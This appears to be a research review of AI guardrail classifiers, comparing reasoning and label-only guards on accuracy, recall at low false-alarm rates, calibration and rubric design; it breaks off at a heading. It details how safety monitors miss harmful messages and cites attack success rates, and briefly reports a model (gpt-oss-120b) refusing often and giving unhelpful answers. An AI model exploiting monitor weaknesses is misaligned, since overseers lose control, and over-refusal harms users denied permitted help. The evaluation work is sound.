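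*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, has a more useful design. It runs three of its guards, IBM's Granite Guardian and two from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, both with and without reasoning. The test uses 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Each guard applies either its built-in categories or one broad policy, so the test covers the kind of task on which Na found no benefit. The written conclusions cover speed and the balance between missed harm and false alarms, but not whether reasoning improves accuracy.

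### The same guard with reasoning on and off

NVIDIA has published its own results for both Nemotron guards, which are built on Google's Gemma 3 4B. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a guard that can write one sentence of reasoning before its verdict. Turning reasoning on lowered its average F1 on standard tests from 84.8% to 84.2%, but raised its F1 on custom policies from 85.7% to 86.8%.

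The newer model, which also accepts images, has more uneven results. The table gives the F1 scores from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) for nine custom policies. The first four policies come from DynaGuardrail and the rest from CoSA.

| Policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 91% | 86% | −5 |
| Financial advice | 84% | 85% | +1 |
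| Tax advice | 86% | 89% | +3 |
| Prompt injection | 90% | 88% | −2 |
| Game development | 72% | 83% | +11 |
| Public prosecutor | 73% | 76% | +3 |
| Book publisher | 81% | 82% | +1 |
| Arabic language learning | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Film production | 86% | 73% | −13 |

Film production, the setting closest to the question about blowing up a fake hospital, has the largest loss. Game development has the largest gain, as it did in the earlier NVIDIA study with Llama. The CoSA settings appear to contain few messages, so a few verdicts could account for either change.

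Reasoning added an average of 6.4 points across the five CoSA settings for the Llama guard, 1.6 for the first Nemotron guard and 0.4 for the newer one. The Llama guard wrote much longer reasoning, while both Nemotron guards were trained on short traces. This difference may explain the gap, since the Llama study found that one-sentence reasoning loses most of the benefit on CoSA. Model size could also be responsible, since the Llama guard has twice as many parameters.

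Comparing two modes of one model can mislead because both modes share the same training. If learning from reasoning traces also improves the guard's direct answers, the comparison will underestimate the value of the traces. If training on two formats makes either mode worse, the comparison could overestimate or underestimate it. Na's method avoids this problem by training two separate copies.

The guardrail company General Analysis sells a "thinking" guard and a faster one. On public test sets, the thinking guard had an F1 of 90.6%, compared with 89.9% for the faster one. It led by 0.3 points on the company's own set of attacks and by 0.2 points on very long inputs. The thinking guard started from a version of Qwen3 that already reasons, so the two may also differ in their base models.

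*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* compares LR-Guard, which reasons in hidden steps, with the guard it learned from, which writes its reasoning out. LR-Guard had a higher F1 on prompts in six of nine settings. Even if reasoning during training helps, a guard may not need to write out its reasoning when it classifies a message.

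### Unnecessary reasoning or easy tests

Na offers two possible explanations for the LeanGuard results. Written reasoning may be unnecessary for moderation, or the standard benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

Several findings suggest that the benchmarks are easy. Na found that a single weighted sum of the numbers inside LeanGuard ranked a random harmful message above a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. LeanGuard also matched GuardReasoner-1B while reading only the first 512 tokens of each text, so the test sets rarely require a guard to connect distant details in a long conversation. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) similarly found that small classifiers built on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 detected attacks on chatbots better than defences that need more compute, and remained competitive on new datasets.

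*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about Roblox's guard, describes existing safety benchmarks as close to saturation, though the best guards in Na's comparison score about 83%. Both could be true if many of the remaining "errors" come from wrong or debatable labels, because better moderation would then not raise scores much.

If a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong at random, a guard with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

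a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε).

The measured gap between two guards is therefore their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 10% of labels are wrong, a true advantage of 2 points is measured as 1.6 points. Label errors spread evenly over a test set would shrink a large benefit from reasoning but not hide it.

Label errors concentrated on ambiguous messages could completely hide an accuracy gain from reasoning. Suppose a tenth of the messages are ambiguous, and reasoning raises a guard's accuracy on them from 60% to 80% and changes nothing else. With perfect labels, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. If the labels on the ambiguous messages are no better than coin flips (ε = 0.5), the measured gain is zero. Supporters of reasoning expect it to help most with ambiguous messages, which are also the ones annotators are most likely to disagree about.

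*CourtGuard* (2026) lists examples of these errors, in which messages that broke a policy were labeled "safe" in public benchmarks, including JailJudge. The CourtGuard system picked out these cases itself, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

Liu and colleagues' relabelling gives another indication, but a one-sided one, because it covered only GuardReasoner's mistakes. With the corrected labels, F1 on prompts rose by 8.8 points for GuardReasoner 8B, 3.3 for GPT-4o with reasoning, and 0.9 for Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning used to train GuardReasoner, so the two are likely to give the same verdict on borderline cases.

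Reasoning guards aren't automatically more accurate on harder tests either. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested guards on 13 datasets that included disguised attacks, instructions hidden in documents and attempts to extract secret information. Qwen3Guard 8B, which gives a label directly, was right 68% of the time on average and missed 46% of the texts it should have flagged. The reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was right 69% of the time and missed 49%. These scores leave plenty of room for reasoning to help, yet the reasoning guard was only one point more accurate, despite being more than twice the size.

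Bad labels don't explain all of the low scores. Faulkner and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets, then asked it to predict whether each verdict was correct. It was right about 83% of the time for gpt-oss-safeguard with its best set of instructions. A guard's verdict and whether it is correct together determine the label, so GPT-5.4 was in effect a much more accurate classifier than the guard on the same texts.

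This result counts against the idea that reasoning helps on any sufficiently difficult test. It isn't conclusive, because the two guards differ in base model and training, and many of the datasets test security rather than harmful content. *PolyGuard* is another demanding test, with policies from eight fields, including finance and law. The paper tested 19 guards and found that many did much better on some types of risk than on others. Running Na's two Llama models on *PolyGuard* would show whether reasoning helps with specialist policies.

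For short messages under familiar categories, the evidence favours Na's first explanation. Any gain from writing out the reasoning is probably less than a point. For policies given to a guard only after deployment, the results are too inconsistent to support a general claim.

### What multi-step and custom policies would show

Na expects reasoning to help with multi-step policies, but having several conditions doesn't always make a rule hard to apply. Take the pharmacy that lets verified staff ask about dosages but requires a prescription on file for controlled drugs. A guard could apply its rule by adding up points:

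score = 2 × (verified staff) + 1 × (prescription on file) − 1 × (controlled drug).

Each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the guard allows the question if the score is at least 2. When staff ask about a controlled drug, the score is 1 without a prescription and 2 with one. When anyone else asks, the score is at most 1. A classifier that can recognise the three facts can therefore apply the rule with a single weighted sum.

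A weighted sum of separate details can't capture a rule that depends on whether two of them match. For example, if the prescription must name the same drug as the question, neither name alone is enough to tell whether the rule is met. A network with many layers can still learn to compare the names, but it may need many examples. A reasoning guard could write down both names and compare them, even if it had never seen the rule before.

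A good experiment would train two copies of a model on hundreds of varied policies, one copy with written reasoning and one without, and test both on new policies with one, two or four linked conditions. The researchers could write each message from a known set of facts and work out the correct verdict from the policy, which would remove most labelling disputes. If reasoning is unnecessary, both copies should lose accuracy at the same rate as the number of conditions grows. If current benchmarks are too easy to show its benefit, the copies should be equally accurate on policies with one condition, and the reasoning copy should be more accurate on policies with several.

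## Which type works at low false-alarm rates?

Most accuracy comparisons between guards use F1 on test sets where a large share of the messages are harmful. In real traffic nearly every message is harmless, which can reverse the ranking of two guards. The table compares guard A, which catches 76.9% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 15.3% of harmless ones, with guard B, which catches 40% but wrongly flags 1%.

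| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 if half the messages are harmful | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| F1 if 1% of the messages are harmful | 9.1% | 33.5% |
| Harmful messages caught in a million, if 1% are harmful | 7,690 | 4,000 |
| False alarms in the same million | 151,470 | 9,900 |

Guard A looks far better on a balanced test set, but in the realistic case fewer than 5% of its flags are correct, compared with 29% of guard B's. Recall and the false-positive rate are better guides to deployment than F1 because they don't depend on how common harm is. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard adapted to local language use, reports from field experience that false positives can seriously degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs.

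Both columns come from a single 8-billion-parameter model that Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple. Guard A is the model with written reasoning at its default threshold, and guard B is the model with reasoning turned off and a stricter threshold.

### How Apple ran the comparison

The study covers two tasks. In safety classification, the model judges whether a prompt or a reply is safe, using nine of the test sets from the GuardReasoner evaluation. In hallucination detection, it judges whether a document supports an answer, using six datasets.

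The team tested three kinds of model. Five were ordinary chatbots from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which reasoned only when prompted to. Three were reasoning models, which reason by default, so the team inserted an empty reasoning section to test them without reasoning. The rest were fine-tuned for the task. For safety, this was a Llama 3 8B trained on GuardReasoner's data, and for hallucinations, two sizes of an existing model called Lynx.

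They obtained a score from each model as follows:

1. Without reasoning, they added the beginning of an answer to the prompt, stopping where the label belongs.
2. They read the probabilities that the model gave "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token, and rescaled the two to add up to 1.
3. With reasoning, they let the model finish its reasoning first, then added the same beginning and read the same two probabilities.
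4. They set the threshold for a false-positive rate of at most 1% and measured recall.

The table gives the averages for safety classification.

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
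| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the nine models, usually by less than three points, but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate for all nine. The fine-tuned model lost recall on all nine test sets, and its recall with reasoning was zero on replies from HarmBench and XSTest.

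The trade-off was larger in hallucination detection. Reasoning raised the smaller Lynx model's accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 46.5% to 35.4%. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall was slightly higher with reasoning.

### A million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1% of them harmful. This is how the fine-tuned safety model would perform at four false-positive rates if its test results carried over.

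| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught, no reasoning | Harmful prompts caught, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 1,980 | 370 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 4,000 | 1,380 |
| 3% | 29,700 | 5,480 | 3,220 |
| 5% | 49,500 | 6,260 | 4,600 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier would catch 2,620 more harmful prompts with reasoning turned off, and reviewers would read about the same number of false alarms. About 29% of the flags would be correct without reasoning, compared with 12% with it.

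The exact recall figures are less certain than the direction of the gap. Chegini and colleagues report recall separately for each test set and then average the results, whereas an operator may have to use one threshold for all its traffic. Some of the test sets are also small. HarmBench has 329 harmless replies, so a 1% limit allows only three false alarms, and a few unusual replies can determine the result.

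Wrong labels matter more here than for F1. Suppose 3% of the messages labelled harmless are really harmful. A perfect guard would score them as high as any other harmful message, but each one it flagged would count as a false alarm. Staying within the 1% limit would therefore reduce its measured recall to about 33%. Both modes were tested on the same labels, so such errors probably don't explain the gap between them, but they could make both look worse than they are.

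### Why errors look certain after reasoning

With reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave most messages a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong, a pattern Chegini and colleagues call polarisation. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, including those for many of its mistakes. Raising the threshold can remove false alarms without losing correct flags only if the false alarms have lower scores, and polarisation pushes the scores of both towards 1.

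To find out when this happens, the team cut the reasoning short after each token and read the score at that point. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the predicted probability of being unsafe rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the reasoning went on. The average score across all false alarms also rose. Some rise is inevitable because a harmless message counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 0.5, but the scores approached 1.

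A short calculation shows how much this can cost. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, a guard with recall R and false-positive rate F could reach a lower rate α only by dropping some of its flags at random. Its recall would then be

R × α / F.

For the fine-tuned model with reasoning, that is 76.9% × 1 / 15.3, or about 5%. Its actual recall was 13.8%, so the small differences between scores near 1 still carried some information, though much less than the scores without reasoning did.

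The formula also shows that polarisation is harmless when a guard rarely raises false alarms, because it then has few flags to drop to reach the target false-positive rate. On a hallucination dataset about COVID-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers, and its recall at 1% false positives was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that the scores are extreme because the verdict token only copies the conclusion the model has already reached in its reasoning. If a guard misreads the question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film and writes that the user is planning an attack, "unsafe" is almost certain to come next. The token's probability then measures how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict, even if the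 reasoning is wrong.

In tests on three Qwen3 models, a model's reasoning about one message was replaced with its reasoning about another message that had received the opposite verdict. On the OpenAI moderation set, this flipped the verdict in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict again had a probability near 1. Each model also answered every message 64 times. In 95% to 99.8% of the answers, the verdict token had a probability above 0.99, so drawing another answer rarely produces a less extreme score.

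Direct-label classifiers can be overconfident too. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, which gives its label without reasoning, made wrong predictions with more than 90% confidence substantially more often than their own LLaDA-Guard. But Qwen3Guard was also among the best at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones, and overconfidence reduces recall at a fixed false-positive rate only if it also worsens that ranking.

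### Asking the model how sure it is

An operator could ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 instead of using the token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on QwQ-32B, using the same instructions for both. The table gives average recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the safety sets.

| Source of the score | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
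| Probability of the label token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token scores without reasoning were about twice as good as the best stated scores. Reasoning improved the stated scores but worsened the token scores. The stated scores had zero recall on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with it.

The two methods usually rank messages similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated scores fail because they take so few values. For example, a model might give a score of 95 to half of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones, and never give a higher score. A threshold of 95 would then exceed the 1% false-alarm limit, and any higher threshold would catch no harmful messages.

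The instructions also affect the token scores. When QwQ-32B used reasoning, its recall was 8.1% under the study's ordinary instructions and 16.8% when they also asked for a confidence figure. An operator should therefore choose a threshold using the exact instructions the guard will run with.

### Two remedies that Apple tried

The first remedy is to run the model both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. It worked well on hallucination detection. On the COVID-19 dataset, QwQ-32B's averaged score reached 79.2% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, higher than with either mode alone.

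The study's appendix also gives averaged scores on the safety sets for the five ordinary chatbots. With averaging, the chatbots' recall at 1% false positives was between 3.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher than with reasoning turned off. Averaging therefore roughly reversed the loss of recall caused by reasoning but added little beyond that. At the default threshold, four of the five models were more accurate with averaging than without reasoning. An operator who wants that improvement has to run reasoning on every message.

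The second remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference without reasoning, but the models still did better overall without reasoning than with it.

### LeanGuard's results

Na found a similar gap between two guards. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard, the small encoder that gives only labels, had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The two also differ in architecture and pretraining, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The fairest test would compare Na's two Llama models, which share a base, but Na doesn't report their recall at that rate.

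A later paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), covers guards that also read images. It reports that 99.8% of the scores from a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard were at 0 or 1. With a 1% limit on false positives, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Rounding may have made this worse. Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format that can't represent any value between about 0.996 and 1. If the final probabilities also used that format, scores such as 0.999 and 0.9999 would both have been rounded to 1. Computing the scores at higher precision would be an easy way to check.

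ResponseGuard, the label-only guard in the same paper, has smoother scores. On average, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. But when it checked replies sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it still interrupted 28.5% of the harmless replies, while stopping 95.0% of the harmful ones before they finished. An operator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but Na doesn't report how many harmful replies ResponseGuard would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

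### Why Apple found an accuracy gain and LeanGuard's study didn't

The two studies' results agree at low false-positive rates but differ on overall accuracy. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Apple's fine-tuned model by 3.7 points, while Na's two Llama models had almost the same F1. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers trained the version without reasoning.

Na trained a separate model to output only labels. Apple's appendix describes only one fine-tuned safety model, trained for three passes on examples that all include reasoning. To test it without reasoning, the team made it output the label immediately, which it had not been trained to do.

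The results before fine-tuning support this explanation. The original Llama 3 8B was more accurate without reasoning (80.0%) than with it (77.7%). Fine-tuning raised its accuracy with reasoning by 2.9 points and lowered its accuracy without reasoning by 3.1, so about half of the shift in favour of reasoning came from the drop in accuracy without it.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Apple measured it at the default of 0.5, which suited the fine-tuned model's scores with reasoning better than its scores without. On the OpenAI moderation set, accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. Yet the model ranked a random harmful passage above a random harmless one more often without reasoning (95.0% of the time) than with it (92.1%). The model therefore probably needs a different threshold when used without reasoning, and changing it could recover some of the lost accuracy.

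If this explanation is right, the accuracy gap should shrink when a model is trained in both modes. In *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a team at Capital One trained a small Gemma model on three versions of each example: one with reasoning, one without, and one with reasoning only for difficult policies. The model's average F1 was 89.7% with reasoning and 89.3% without. Sreedhar and colleagues' two-mode guard also scored about the same in both modes on standard tests.

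Reasoning helped more on hard cases, which AdaGuard defines as those that three other models tended to disagree about. On these cases, turning reasoning on raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points, both before training and after the first stage. For an NVIDIA Nemotron model, it raised F1 from 21.8% to 44.9% after full training, while easy cases barely changed. Near the end of the Gemma model's training, when the model chose to reason, reasoning corrected about 23% of its verdicts but changed about 17% from right to wrong.

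Kazemi Rad and colleagues used the same automated process to build their set of new policies and their training data. They report F1 but not recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so reasoning could help with hard cases and still be a poor choice for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

Apple's training method also affects its main result. Reasoning lowered the Llama model's recall at 1% false positives by only 2.3 points before fine-tuning, but by 26.2 points afterwards. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples therefore created most of that gap, although QwQ-32B and K2-Think showed gaps of almost 24 points without any training for moderation. None of these studies trained two copies of the same model, one with reasoning and one without, and compared their recall at 1% false positives.

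### Attempts to calibrate reasoning guards

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by the same number. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.999 becomes 0.97. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on six general-purpose models used as moderators, all overconfident. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. But it keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

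Training can change which type works better at low false-alarm rates. Yaldiz and colleagues modified the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Their method keeps the probability of the verdict token high when the verdict is right, and pushes the probabilities towards an even split between "safe" and "unsafe" when it is wrong. The rest of the reasoning is rewarded as usual. The table shows results on the OpenAI moderation set after training on 500 of its examples.

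| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | Calibration error, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | Calibration error, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.7% | 3.5% | 88.1% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning, usual reward | 87.8% | 12.2% | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, calibration added | 88.6% | 8.7% | 88.5% | 7.1% |

The new method removed about a third of the calibration error with little change in accuracy, but the label-only models were still better calibrated. The paper doesn't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so it's unclear whether the method also makes errors easier to separate from correct flags.

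The table also shows that reasoning gave the smallest model a 4.1-point advantage over label-only training, but gave the largest model only 0.7 points. Na's models had more than 127,000 training examples, so reasoning may help most when both the model and the training set are small. The training methods also differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than Na's.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) trained a guard to write out its reasoning and then a risk score from 0 to 100. The reward falls as the score moves away from a target set by a larger model, which encourages use of the whole scale. With thresholds tuned for strict, moderate and loose policies, the guard's F1 on prompts averaged 81.8%, compared with 75.1% for Qwen3Guard with thresholds tuned the same way. But half of the test messages are benign and the study reports only F1, so the results don't show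 how well the guard works at low false-alarm rates. A written score can also produce the ties that hurt QwQ-32B, so an operator would need to check how many harmless messages share each high score.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence estimate before it reasons and another afterwards. The first estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the second how likely its answer is to be correct. This improved calibration in mathematics and question answering, but the paper doesn't test the method on moderation.

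A guard can also avoid the problem by producing its score before any reasoning. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose first token is the risk category. The system flags the message only if that token's probability passes a threshold, which the operator can adjust for each category. The guard then writes an explanation only when someone needs one.

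## How the design of the rubric affects agreement and consistency

An operator who has chosen a guard and a threshold still has to decide how to write the rules. Two rubrics can express the same policy but lead to different verdicts. Some formats make judges agree more often simply because they leave less room to differ.

### One rule about threats, written four ways

Suppose a forum bans threats of physical harm against real people, and a user writes, "If my landlord comes round again, he'll be leaving in an ambulance." Judge A, who could be a person or a model, reads this as a threat. Judge B reads it as angry exaggeration. The table shows how they might answer under four versions of the rule. The rubrics and answers are invented.

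| Format | Rubric | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Does the message threaten a real person with physical harm? | yes | no |
| Category list | Direct threat; conditional threat; call for others to commit violence; wish that someone comes to harm; none of these | conditional threat | none of these |
| Severity scale | 1: no hostility. 2: hostile, but no serious suggestion of harm. 3: implied or conditional threat. 4: clear threat against an identifiable person. 5: threat with a plan, a time or a weapon. | 3 | 2 |
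| Checklist | (a) Does the message describe an injury? (b) Is the target a real person? (c) Would the writer cause the injury? (d) Is the writer serious? Flag if all four answers are yes. | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, no |

The yes-or-no question shows that the judges disagree but not why. The category list shows how judge A read the message, which helps if the forum handles conditional and direct threats differently. It also creates new disagreements, because a third judge who agrees with judge A that the message should be removed might call it a direct threat.

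The severity scale is flawed because its levels overlap. This message fits level 3 because the threat is conditional, but it also fits level 4 because the landlord is identifiable. Two judges who understand the message in the same way could therefore give it different scores. If the forum removes everything from level 4 up, one judge would remove the message and the other would keep it.

The checklist narrows the disagreement to question (d), so the forum knows it needs a rule about exaggeration. But the checklist also gives the judge four chances to make a mistake instead of one.

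Published scales can have similar flaws. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 20 scales, each from 1 to 5, to score the answers and written reasoning of 15 AI models. On its scale for physical harm, level 1 means a text contains no instructions for causing harm and actively discourages violence. Level 4 is for step-by-step instructions, and level 5 for detailed instructions for weapons or mass harm. A plain death threat contains no instructions, so a judge who follows the wording closely would score it low, while one who considers the danger would score it high.

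### A new checklist for every prompt

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, made checklists much more specific. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has a separate rubric for each of its 3,489 prompts. The team, from Tencent and Beijing Normal University, built and used the rubrics as follows:

1. They collected public safety guidelines from the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere, and extracted 204 provisions.
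2. A language model turned these into 84 categories of harm, each with a definition, general principles, a list of dangerous behaviours and a list of permitted ones. Safety experts revised the drafts.
3. For each prompt, the language model Hy3 read the rules for the relevant category and wrote a rubric. On average, a rubric has 4.5 yes-or-no questions about specific harms, each with its own exemptions, such as refusals or factual discussion. It also has eight fixed questions about how useful the response is.
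4. A judge model answers each question about harm and records its evidence and any exemption that applies. The response counts as unsafe if at least one answer is "yes" and no exemption covers it.

To test the method, three experts labelled 236 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 97.9% of them. The team compared the rubrics with two simpler prompts. A generic prompt asked whether the response was harmful without giving criteria, while a category prompt supplied the category's definition and rules. The table shows how often each judge model matched the experts' majority label.

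| Judge model | Generic prompt | Category definition and rules | Rubric for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

With the rubrics, Hy3 matched the experts on 95.3% of the 236 responses, compared with 86.9% when it had only the category's rules. The best trained classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored 87.3%, and Llama Guard 4 scored 84.3%.

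Giving the models a policy made little difference by itself. The experts, who had the same category rules but did not see the rubrics, nearly always agreed with one another. So the rules were enough for people, but the models also needed a rubric that spelled out what the rules meant for each prompt. For a question about inhaling gas, for example, the rubric tells the judge to look for production steps or places to buy the gas.

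The experiment can't show that the rubrics caused the whole gain. Both simpler prompts asked for a one-word answer, while the rubric judge recorded evidence, so part of the improvement may come from writing more. Asking for evidence with the category prompt would have separated the two effects. The category prompt also checked long conversations one turn at a time and marked the whole conversation unsafe if any turn looked unsafe, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. Hy3 may have benefited from judging with rubrics it wrote itself, though the other two models also gained 5.5 and 6.8 points over the category rules.

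The rubrics made the three models agree more with one another too. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges after allowing for chance, ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 with the category rules and from 0.83 to 0.86 with the rubrics. But all three models read the same rubrics, so they would share any mistakes in them, though experts who reviewed 252 rubrics rejected only one.

The rubric shows developers what to fix in responses that a binary classifier would only label "unsafe". For example, one prompt asks the chatbot to play a charming man who explains cream-gas canisters, including how inhaling the gas feels and how to make them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the effects sound pleasant without enough warning. GLM-5.2 also gave production steps, and MiniMax-M3 added ways to obtain the gas. The usefulness questions reveal a different problem in gpt-oss-120b. It rarely gave unsafe answers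 but mostly scored below 1.5 out of 3 for usefulness, partly because it refused so often.

However, the experts labelled only the overall verdict, and a judge can reach the correct verdict by ticking the wrong item. The 95.3% therefore doesn't show how often the answers to individual questions are right.

The method would also be harder to use in a live guard. DiagSafe's rubric writer was given the category of harm beforehand. A live system would have to identify the category and then write roughly 4,000 characters of criteria for every new prompt.

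### Why finer scales lower agreement

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two-level and three-level grading on reports written by AI research tools, not on safety tasks. Nine experts and three language models judged whether each report met criteria such as making a clear recommendation. With three options (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied), the models' macro F1 against the experts was between 53% and 57%. When the team merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", macro F1 rose to between 72% and 76%.

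Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative. But much of the increase in macro F1 when partial credit is removed comes simply from having fewer options. Macro F1 averages the scores for each option, so a judge guessing at random would score about 17 points higher with two equally common options (50%) than with three (33%).

Merging levels can never lower raw agreement, because two scores that match before the merge still match afterwards. Suppose two judges score 100 messages from 1 to 5. They match on 70 and differ by one level on the other 30. In eight of those 30, one judge gives a 2 and the other a 3. If the forum flags every message scored 3 or higher, the judges' verdicts differ only on those eight, so agreement rises from 70% to 92% although neither judge has changed a score. The original scores still contain more information,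 because anyone can derive the verdicts from them but not the reverse.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a safety test that compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with people's scores on 100 chatbot responses in each of four Indian languages. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Language | Scores from 1 to 5 | Safe or unsafe, with 3 and above unsafe |
|---|---|---|
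| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.84 instead of 0.89 for Bengali, which would make the gain there very small. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so guessing doesn't explain the gap. Merging the levels removes many near misses, such as a 1 and a 2, which ordinary kappa counts as heavily as a 1 and a 5.

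The result also depends on the cut-off. Mondal and colleagues measured agreement with a cut-off of 3 but counted an attack on a chatbot as successful only if the response scored 4 or 5. In Punjabi, the judge model and the human raters agreed perfectly at a cut-off of 3. At a cut-off of 4, the judge model counted 72 successful attacks in a sample of 100 and the human raters counted 68.

Changing the cut-off can reverse which chatbot looks safer. In Punjabi, 73.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses scored 4 or 5, compared with 65.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's, so Qwen looks less safe with a cut-off of 4. But Llama gave many more responses at level 3, where the chatbot partly complied with the request. With a cut-off of 3, Llama looks less safe, with a failure rate of 89.7% compared with Qwen's 82.9%. In a yes-or-no rubric, the wording of the question would have set the cut-off, and readers would not have seen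 that there was a choice.

Other teams set different thresholds. Li, Hou and colleagues use 4, while Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, use 2 for simulated counselling sessions. The latter study's automated attacks succeeded between 91.4% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the chatbot. The attacks stopped as soon as a conversation reached level 2, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the chatbots failed severely.

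Agreement on a five-level scale can also be high. In *Chain of Risk*, judge models gave exactly the same score as people 84.7% of the time for written reasoning and 86.7% for final answers, slightly more often than people matched one another. But each of the 80 texts was scored on all 20 scales, most of which probably didn't apply to it. A text about weapons, for example, would usually get an obvious 1 for copyright and for election interference. Two judges who each gave 1s to a random 80% of the items would match at least 64% of the time. When judging whether a text was unsafe, models and people agreed with a kappa of 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers, lower than any of the safe-or-unsafe figures from *IndicSafeEval*.

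More levels don't always mean less agreement, either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that 12 people and six language models gave to 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Its measure of agreement penalised large gaps between scores more than small ones. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale, less on 0–100 and least on 0–10. Judges could use fractions on every scale, so the shortest one didn't force them into fewer values. Each model's scores stayed fairly consistent across the scales on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements, but varied more on open-ended questions about the quality of a text.

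This study didn't include a yes-or-no scale. Sharma et al. and Mondal et al. produced their two-level results by merging finer scores, so those results don't show whether judges would decide differently if asked directly for a yes or no.

### How errors add up across criteria

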